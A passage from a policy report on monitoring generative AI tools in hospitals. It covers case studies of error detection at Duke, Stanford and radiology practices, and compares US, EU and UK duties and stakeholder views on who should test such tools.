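Duke's experience is closest to the worked example. In April 2026, clinicians evaluating a Scout prompt for discharge summaries found that the model sometimes misread a written description of a dose and added up the numbers incorrectly. The output looked plausible, and only reviewers who knew how clinicians write such notes could spot the error. Duke changed the prompt so that the model copies medication details word for word and never calculates a dose. By June it had extended the rule to every Scout user, and no faulty summary had reached a patient's chart.

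A month after the dose error, Duke's team found that Scout could in rare cases lose its evidence partway through a task and might then answer without any. The team moved the check for evidence to just before the final answer and added two tests that run before every release. Staff found both faults by testing, not by routinely sampling live output. This supports doing triggered tests well, but it may also reflect what Duke chose to report, since Yeh and colleagues say they do not have a complete record of incidents.

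Keyes's team produces automated reports that compare patients' charts with answers from Stanford's record-search system, which more than 4,000 clinicians had used. The August 2025 report showed that one older model, GPT-4o mini, made unsupported claims at a much higher rate than the other two in use, so the team recommended retiring it. Keyes did not say whether any of those claims had affected a patient.

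The radiology practice that spoke to FDA's advisers in 2024 had looked for patterns in its errors. Kottler (2024), in *Technological Innovation & Considerations for Post Market Performance Monitoring in Radiology*, broke down the 4.8% of AI drafts with significant errors:

| Type of error | Share of drafts |
|---|---|
| Other hallucinations | 1.7% |
| Missed findings | 1.3% |
| Wrong recommendations | 1.0% |
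| Wrong side or part of the body | 0.6% |
| Wrong numbers | 0.2% |

One draft suggested that fluid in a 55-year-old man's pelvis might come from a ruptured ovarian cyst. In another case, the radiologist had not said which thigh bone was affected, and the tool filled in the wrong side. A hospital can teach these patterns to the people who edit the drafts. Kottler also compared ways to monitor such a tool. Automatic comparison with the final report can run continuously but gives slow results at small sites. Expert review can detect over-reliance but is expensive, and user feedback is fast but comes from a biased sample. The slides give results from only one round of validation, so they don't show whether the error rate later changed.

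In Britain, Leeds Teaching Hospitals and NHS Greater Glasgow and Clyde tried FAMOS, the monitoring service that Luis and colleagues evaluated. It processed 898 past chest X-rays at one site and 564 at the other, and results reached the dashboard in about 20 seconds. At Leeds it flagged 78 images as unusual, and most had real problems such as poor positioning.

Readers at one site, Glasgow, agreed with the AI more often as time went on, but this is weaker evidence of automation bias than early accounts suggested. The regulator's report called it a pattern of over-reliance. The Glasgow readers were trainees, some working at night, while most Leeds readers were experienced radiographers. But no reader's agreement crossed the statistical limit for a real change in behaviour, and the researchers had no correct answers to check the readers against. Before a hospital blames clinicians for rising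 agreement, it should check whether they still catch planted errors.

Canvas Medical reports the most improvement. Between September and December, the share of users' comments on Hyperscribe that reported errors fell from 79% to 30%. This is weak evidence that errors became rarer, because there were only 107 comments and users may have started sending more praise. Across seven versions, the median test score rose from 84% to 95%, but most of the gain came when the company moved to newer foundation models.

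None of these accounts shows that monitoring a generative tool after release prevented harm to patients. Duke's team says it has not established Scout's effect on safety, and the FAMOS study did not evaluate what happened after an alarm. Duke's dose error is the best evidence that testing can stop a dangerous fault, but it happened before release. A convincing study might introduce live monitoring at twenty hospitals in random order and compare the number of serious errors left in signed summaries before and after each hospital starts. Until someone runs such a study, a hospital has to justify its 65 hours a month by the errors its reviewers find and correct.

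## Who must test, and who should: hospitals, manufacturers and other authorities

No federal rule requires a US hospital to run a protocol like the one for discharge summaries. Hospitals have other duties that affect how they use AI, and some of these cover tools that FDA does not regulate as devices. They also receive a good deal of nonbinding advice.

### What applies to US hospitals outside device law

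| Source | Who it applies to | What it asks for once a tool is in use | Status |
|---|---|---|---|
| Medicare's conditions of participation | Hospitals that bill Medicare | A quality programme that tracks medical errors | Binding, but does not mention AI |
| Joint Commission and CHAI guidance | Any health care organisation | Regular testing, scaled to risk | Voluntary |
| Joint Commission AI certification | Organisations that apply | Monitoring of safety and performance | Voluntary |
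| Section 1557 rule | Providers and insurers that receive federal money | Reasonable efforts to find and reduce discrimination | Binding |
| Health IT certification rule | Developers of certified record systems | Information for users about the AI they supply | Binding on developers from 2025; the government has proposed removing it |
| State laws | Varies by state | Mostly review of individual outputs, or disclosure to patients | Binding in that state |

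Medicare requires a hospital to track medical errors, analyse their causes and take preventive action. A wrong dose in an AI-written summary is a medical error, so these duties apply once someone finds it, but the rule lets the hospital decide how thoroughly to check for such errors.

The most specific advice comes from the September 2025 joint guidance of the Joint Commission, a private body that accredits most US hospitals, and the Coalition for Health AI (CHAI), whose members include health systems and technology companies. Katten's *New Joint Commission Guidance On The Use Of Artificial Intelligence In Healthcare* describes it as a first, high-level framework. According to Fierce Healthcare's *CHAI and Joint Commission release guiding document for health systems using AI*, hospitals should name the people responsible for monitoring, test their tools regularly and put more effort into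 riskier ones. They should also ask vendors how they validated a product and whether they can validate it locally.

A hospital can build its own monitoring system or pay another company, such as the one that supplies its record system, to monitor its tools. Hiring a company is sensible for a hospital without data scientists. But if that company also sells the AI tool, it would be checking its own work, so the hospital should at least see the individual errors as well as the summary score.

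The Joint Commission launched a voluntary AI certification in 2026. It covers governance, data management, bias, monitoring and staff training, according to Fierce Healthcare's *Joint Commission launches voluntary AI certification program for healthcare organizations*. Organisations can apply even if the Joint Commission does not accredit them. The certificate applies to the organisation and does not validate any product, so a vendor can't use a customer's certificate as evidence that its summariser works. CHAI has published playbooks to help hospitals prepare. Healthcare Innovation's *CHAI Releases AI Governance Playbooks; Joint Commission Launches Certification* reports that more than 100 health care organisations helped develop them, and that they cover eight subjects, including managing outside suppliers.

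None of this was part of accreditation by April 2026, when *Academic Pediatrics* published the commentary *New guidance on responsible use of AI*. This matters because hospitals generally rely on accreditation to bill insurers, although they can also qualify for Medicare through a state inspection. The commentary suggests that the guidance may be aspirational for many hospitals but could plausibly affect their liability. For instance, if an AI summary harmed a patient, the patient's lawyer could ask why the hospital had not followed published advice to test the tool.

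**The non-discrimination rule** is binding and covers more than devices. Section 1557 of the Affordable Care Act bars discrimination in health programmes that receive federal money. A 2024 rule applies the ban to "patient care decision support tools", which range from paper flowcharts to chatbots. Since May 2025, hospitals have had to make reasonable efforts to identify tools whose inputs measure race, colour, national origin, sex, age or disability, and to reduce the risk of discrimination from using them. In October 2025 a federal court struck down the rule's provisions on gender identity, but not its provision on these tools. The American Medical Association opposed that provision, which also applies to physicians.

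The duty to identify such tools is ongoing, so a check at the time of purchase probably isn't enough. The rule doesn't specify an error measure or a testing interval. When officials issued the rule, they said they would expect more of a large hospital with an IT department than of a small practice, and more of a provider that had customised a tool. A generative tool that reads a whole chart will nearly always receive the patient's age and sex, so a cautious hospital would treat it as covered by the rule. Comparing error rates each quarter for patients who need an interpreter, as in the discharge protocol, would be good evidence of reasonable effort.

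From January 2025, the health IT rule required developers of certified record systems to give users facts about the predictive AI they supply, a category broad enough to include some language models. These facts include how often the developer monitors the tool's validity and fairness, and any results from local data. The rule does not entitle a hospital to these facts about a scribe it buys from a separate company. In December 2025 the government proposed to remove the rule's requirements, often called "model cards". A hospital is safer asking for the same facts in its contract, which will still apply if the requirements are removed.

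State laws mostly concern individual outputs. Since September 2025, Texas has required practitioners who use AI for diagnosis to review the records it creates and to tell patients that they use it. California requires a disclaimer on AI-written messages about a patient's clinical information unless a licensed professional has read them first. Illinois bars therapists from letting AI act as a therapist and requires them to review any treatment plan it drafts. Reviewing every note is useful, but it doesn't produce an error rate, and a tool could get steadily worse while each doctor corrected the errors they noticed.

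One California law requires periodic review of an AI tool's performance and outcomes. It applies to insurers that use AI to decide whether care is medically necessary, so it doesn't cover a hospital's note-writing tool. State AI laws may also not last, because in December 2025 President Trump ordered the Justice Department to set up a task force to challenge them in court.

### The European Union gives hospitals a duty to monitor

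The EU's AI Act divides monitoring between the provider of a high-risk AI system, who for a medical device is usually its manufacturer, and the deployer. Article 72 requires the provider to have a monitoring plan and to collect and analyse data on performance throughout the system's life, including data from deployers. Article 26 requires a hospital to:

- use the system according to its instructions, and monitor it on that basis;
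- give oversight to people with the training and authority to do it;
- make sure that any input data it controls are relevant and representative enough for the system's purpose;
- keep the system's automatic logs for at least six months, if it controls them;
- tell the provider and the authorities, and stop using the system, if it has reason to think the system poses a risk to health, safety or rights.

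The duty concerning input data is unusual, and it would cover a hospital that changes its records in a way that makes them unreadable to the tool.

Under the Act, AI in a medical device is high-risk if device law requires an outside body to assess the device before sale, as it does for most software that informs diagnosis or treatment. The Act also lists systems for triaging emergency patients as high-risk. Software that only transcribes a conversation would usually fall outside both groups.

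A manufacturer can combine the monitoring that the AI Act requires with the surveillance it already does under the EU's Medical Device Regulation. That regulation requires it to report a statistically significant increase in non-serious incidents if the increase could significantly affect the balance of benefit and risk. The manufacturer must define its statistical method and observation period in advance. This rule would have helped in the earlier sepsis example, where the chatbot's missed cases doubled but stayed within its labelled limit. The manufacturer would still have had to notice the missed cases, but it couldn't have treated each one as an isolated error within an acceptable rate.

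The AI Act's duties for high-risk systems do not yet apply. They were due to start in August 2026 for the uses the Act lists, such as emergency triage, and in August 2027 for AI in regulated products such as medical devices. In 2026 the European Parliament and the EU's member states agreed to postpone these dates to 2 December 2027 and 2 August 2028 respectively. The European Commission has also proposed moving medical devices to another part of the Act, where most of the high-risk duties would no longer apply to them directly. If that happens, a hospital's duty to monitor an AI device might never take effect.

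Since August 2025, the EU has required suppliers of new general-purpose models to document the models' capabilities and limits for companies that build on them. Suppliers of older models have until August 2027 to comply. FDA has only raised the possibility of supplier documentation, through a master file that would be voluntary. However, the EU rule sets no minimum notice period before a supplier retires a model, so it wouldn't have prevented the discharge-summary vendor's 60-day deadline.

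### Britain asks more of manufacturers, and England of hospitals too

The Medicines and Healthcare products Regulatory Agency (MHRA) regulates devices in Britain. Since June 2025, manufacturers that sell in Great Britain have had to run a documented surveillance system, report serious incidents within 15 days or sooner, and report worsening trends. These rules cover all devices and require no tests specific to AI. Northern Ireland follows EU device law.

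More generative tools may count as medical devices in Britain than in the United States. Under NHS England's 2025 guidance on AI scribes, software that only transcribes speech is probably not a device, but software that uses generative AI to summarise the visit is likely to be one. A manufacturer could therefore have surveillance duties for a product in Britain but not for the same product in the United States.

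In England, an organisation that deploys health software must also follow a clinical safety standard called DCB0160, whether or not the software is a medical device. The organisation has to appoint a clinical safety officer, keep a log of hazards and reassess the risks when something changes. The standard was written for record systems and does not specify sample sizes or error rates, but it gives a named clinician a reason to ask how a new note template will affect the AI that reads it. No US rule does this as directly.

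Britain is also changing its rules for AI. The MHRA plans to move more software out of the lowest risk class, which requires no outside assessment, and in 2025 it set up a national commission to advise on regulating AI in health care. At a conference in Boston in October 2026, British and US regulators discussed frameworks better suited to generative AI, according to RAPS's *FDA, MHRA officials eye streamlined frameworks for regulating genAI*.

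### How many US hospitals can do this work

Surveys of US hospitals have mostly asked about predictive AI, such as sepsis scores. In *Current Use and Evaluation of Artificial Intelligence and Predictive Models in US Hospitals* (2025), Paige Nong and colleagues analysed 2023 answers from 2,425 hospitals and found that 65% used predictive models. Of those, 61% had checked accuracy on their own data and 44% had checked for bias. Hospitals were more likely to have made these checks if they had high operating margins, belonged to a larger system, or had built their own models.

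The next year's figures look better. *Hospital Trends in the Use, Evaluation, and Governance of Predictive AI, 2023–2024*, a data brief from the federal health IT office, reports that 71% of hospitals used predictive AI in 2024, and that 79% of those users evaluated or monitored it after introducing it. If both figures are right, about 56% of all hospitals did so. A national sample gave a similar figure for the same year, 58.1%, so sources that seem to disagree may differ only in whether they take percentages of all hospitals or of those using predictive AI.

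The brief also shows that 86% of hospitals in a larger system used predictive AI, compared with 37% of independent hospitals. This gap makes the evaluation figures look better, because many of the hospitals least able to test AI don't use it and so aren't counted. If those hospitals start buying AI scribes, the share that test their tools could fall even if no hospital does less testing.

A hospital could also answer yes after a single check two years ago. The surveys therefore don't show how many hospitals regularly measure errors in generated text, and the number is probably much smaller than the number that answered yes. Money is part of the difficulty, but a small rural hospital may also write too few summaries to measure an error rate each month.

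Medical practices have similar limits. The Medical Group Management Association, which represents them, told the government that governance capacity, training, infrastructure and money affect whether AI is useful to its members, according to Healthcare Innovation's *What Clinical Groups Told HHS They Need to Accelerate AI Adoption*.

### Hospitals and doctors: the company that sells it should watch it

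FDA received more than 100 comments on its 2025 request about monitoring AI devices, according to Healthcare Dive. The American Hospital Association (2025), which has nearly 5,000 member organisations, argued that vendors and developers must be responsible for the continuing integrity of their products. It asked FDA to set standards for them, including performance measures, thresholds for further evaluation, and a requirement to tell users the results. The American College of Surgeons also supported monitoring after release and wanted vendors, not surgeons, to do it.

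The argument is a good one, because the manufacturer can see changes that a hospital can't, compare results across all its customers, and fix a fault for everyone at once. If 200 hospitals each investigated the same bad update, 199 of the investigations would be redundant. Making hospitals responsible would also favour rich ones. The association reports that many rural and safety-net hospitals have not deployed AI tools because they lack the staff or resources to oversee them.

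Doctors also worry about being blamed for AI mistakes. The American Medical Association wants to limit physicians' liability for AI errors and wants physicians to be full partners in surveillance after release. These aims are reasonably compatible, because a doctor can report that a summary left out a drug without being legally responsible for finding every omission.

Telehealth companies, which may both buy and build AI, also called for manufacturer accountability in the 2026 docket. *ATA Action Responds to FDA on Generative AI Medical Devices* (Pennic, 2026) describes comments from the American Telemedicine Association's advocacy arm, which wants FDA to compare a tool with the care a patient would get without it. In some places, that is a six-month wait or nothing. This comparison is fair when FDA decides whether to allow a tool, but it is a poor way to tell whether the tool has got worse.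 A triage chatbot that misses twice as many emergencies as it did last year needs repair even if the nearest doctor is three hours away.

The hospital association asked FDA to make clear that monitoring standards would not apply to administrative AI or clinical decision support, arguing that extra requirements would delay tools that hospitals build for a few months' use. But scribes and chart summarisers, the generative tools that hospitals use most, largely fall into those categories. The proposal would leave vendors of these tools with no federal duty to monitor them, and hospitals would still have to do the monitoring themselves or go without it.

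### Device makers: the rules already exist

AdvaMed told FDA that "duplicative or prescriptive new requirements" could undermine both safety and innovation. According to RAPS, the Medical Device Manufacturers Association listed the parts of the ISO 13485 quality standard that already apply: collecting feedback, handling complaints, controlling products that fail their specifications, and improving them through surveillance. Olympus, which makes endoscopes, added that manufacturers already analyse device logs and complaints.

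Their best argument is that one testing schedule doesn't suit every product. Software that measures a bone on an X-ray and a chatbot that advises patients about chest pain fail in different ways, and testing both monthly would waste money on the first. A manufacturer could add that many causes of failure are in the hospital. The manufacturer doesn't control the nurses' templates, often can't read the patients' later records, and may never hear that a ward has started using the tool for children. Guidance from the Joint Commission (2025) gives this some support, warning that fitting even FDA-reviewed software into a hospital's existing work can disrupt established processes and lead to errors.

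The claim that existing controls are enough is weaker, because those controls don't specify how to measure an AI's errors or how often to test it. RAPS also reports that problems with risk management, purchasing and outsourcing, and complaint handling are among the most common findings in FDA inspections under the new quality rules. These findings show that some manufacturers don't follow the rules, but they cover devices of every kind, so they don't show that AI companies do badly. An AI manufacturer would depend on these same processes to notice a decline in performance or manage a model supplier.

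The manufacturers' association also suggested that "locked" models, which don't change by themselves after release, may not need monitoring, while models that keep learning might. For generative AI, this is the wrong way to decide what needs monitoring. In the discharge-summary example, the model was locked throughout, but the tool still began omitting pending test results because the hospital had moved them to another field.

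### Patients: count what happens to us

Patients asked FDA for stronger and more open reporting. Andrea Downing, president of the Light Collective, a patients' rights group, wrote that patients experience an AI error as extra visits, extra tests, confusion about a changed care plan, or distress. Most reporting systems have no place to record these. If a chatbot caused a needless trip to hospital, the trip would not count as a death, a serious injury or, in many cases, a malfunction.

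Dan Noyes, an AI strategist who has a chronic illness, asked for patients to be told when AI plays a part in their care and when its model is updated. Knowing this would help them report errors. A patient may well notice that her summary lists the wrong drug, since she knows what she takes, but she can't report it as an AI error if she thinks her doctor wrote the summary. Patients can also report what happened after they left the hospital, including at other hospitals, which the manufacturer and the first hospital may not know about.

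Like clinicians' complaints, patients' reports can reveal new kinds of failure but can't provide an error rate. The hospital association suggested making reports easier to use by adding fields to FDA's adverse event form for the stability of the algorithm and for differences between the training data and the patients a device serves. A field for the model version would be at least as useful and easier to fill in.

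### Shared laboratories and shared data

Other proposals would give some of the testing to a third party. In 2023 Nigam Shah of Stanford and colleagues, several of them founders of CHAI, proposed a national network of laboratories that would test health AI for developers and hospitals. A small hospital could then rely on results it couldn't produce itself. The laboratories would need to be independent of the companies that pay them, which is difficult when the organisations with the most expertise and data also build or sell AI.

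CTA, a trade group for technology companies, acknowledges that there are few established protocols for deciding who should monitor generative tools in health care and how. It wants FDA, developers and health care organisations to work this out in partnership, without burdensome mandates. The U.S. Chamber of Commerce reports that a July 2026 meeting of more than fifty leaders from government, industry and health care also called for closer public-private coordination. Neither group explains who would pay, or what would happen if a company declined to take part.

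Paragon Health Institute, a health policy think tank, proposes a narrower approach in which FDA would inspect the performance of devices already in use if there were objective concerns about the consistency of their output. This would spare most manufacturers, but someone would have to notice a problem before an inspection could start. Paragon also cites former FDA commissioner Robert Califf, who has said that the agency can't by itself oversee AI after release.

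### A changed template and a rare mix-up of two drugs

Two hypothetical failures show what each arrangement would catch. In both, 200 hospitals use a vendor's tool to draft discharge summaries. Each hospital writes 3,000 summaries a month, and about 2% of the drafts normally contain a serious error. The tool would probably not count as a medical device in the United States, but the comparison assumes each group's preferred arrangement would apply to it anyway.

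In the first failure, one hospital changes its template for nurses' notes, and allergies now go into a box that the tool doesn't read. As a result, 180 more of the hospital's drafts omit an allergy each month, and its serious error rate rises from 2% to 8%. Across all 200 hospitals, the rate rises from 2% to 2.03%.

In the second, a new model version confuses two drugs with similar names in one summary out of 20,000. That makes 30 errors a month across all hospitals, but a given hospital will have only about one every seven months.

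| Who looks | Changed template at one hospital | Drug mix-up across 200 hospitals |
|---|---|---|
| The hospital, reading 390 of its drafts a month | Finds about 31 faulty drafts instead of 8 | Has a 2% chance each month of reading even one case |
| The manufacturer, with one combined error rate | Sees almost no change | Sees almost no change |
| The manufacturer, with results by hospital and by type of error | Sees one hospital far above the rest, if that hospital shares its data | Can find it by checking drug names in every draft |
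| The manufacturer's complaint system | Works if staff complain | Gets three complaints a month, if staff report one error in ten |
| Patients | May notice a missing allergy if they read the summary | May notice a wrong drug, but someone has to connect the reports |
| A shared laboratory with 2,000 random test cases | Finds nothing, because its records use another template | Has about a 10% chance of including one case |
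| Hospitals that pool their monthly samples | See one hospital far above the rest | Read about four cases a month among 78,000 drafts |

The hospitals' argument is strong for the drug mix-up. Only an organisation that sees many sites has much chance of finding it, and the vendor can use one program to compare the drug names in all 600,000 drafts with the patients' medicine lists. But a vendor could meet a duty to monitor with a single average score and miss both problems. The standard would have to require results for each hospital and each kind of error, and the hospitals would have to give the vendor enough data to calculate them.

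The template example supports the argument that some failures are local. The vendor might notice that one hospital's allergy field had gone empty, but it wouldn't know why, and only the hospital could have prevented the problem by testing the tool before changing the template. Even a small hospital can run 20 old records through a new template in an afternoon, without any statistics. That is far less work than measuring error rates every month, so a shortage of staff is a weak reason to skip it.

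Complaint handling can catch the drug mix-up, because three similar complaints a month are enough for an attentive company to see a pattern. But this works only if the company records the drug and the model version, and reads complaints from different hospitals together. If it files all three under "inaccurate output", it will probably miss the connection. The FDA surveillance Paragon proposes could also track such complaints, but it would be far too slow to catch a broken template.

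A shared laboratory is the weakest choice for detecting either failure. It is much better for helping a hospital choose among five products. Pooled samples work well for both failures, provided the hospitals describe errors in the same way. Consistent descriptions matter because four drug mix-ups are easy to overlook among some 1,560 serious errors of other kinds. Pooling also requires organisations to share information. The American Hospital Association has complained that differing state privacy laws already make AI tools harder to develop and deploy, and a national monitoring scheme would face the same obstacle.

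The EU's AI Act divides the work roughly along the lines of these two failures. The hospital is responsible for the data it controls, which would include the template, and tells the provider about risks it notices. The provider has to collect results from all its users, which gives it a chance to find the drug mix-up. In the United States, FDA could ask device manufacturers to collect results in this way, but it has no comparable power over a summariser that isn't a device. For now, a hospital that wants its vendor to look for rare errors across all the vendor's customers has to negotiate that in the contract.
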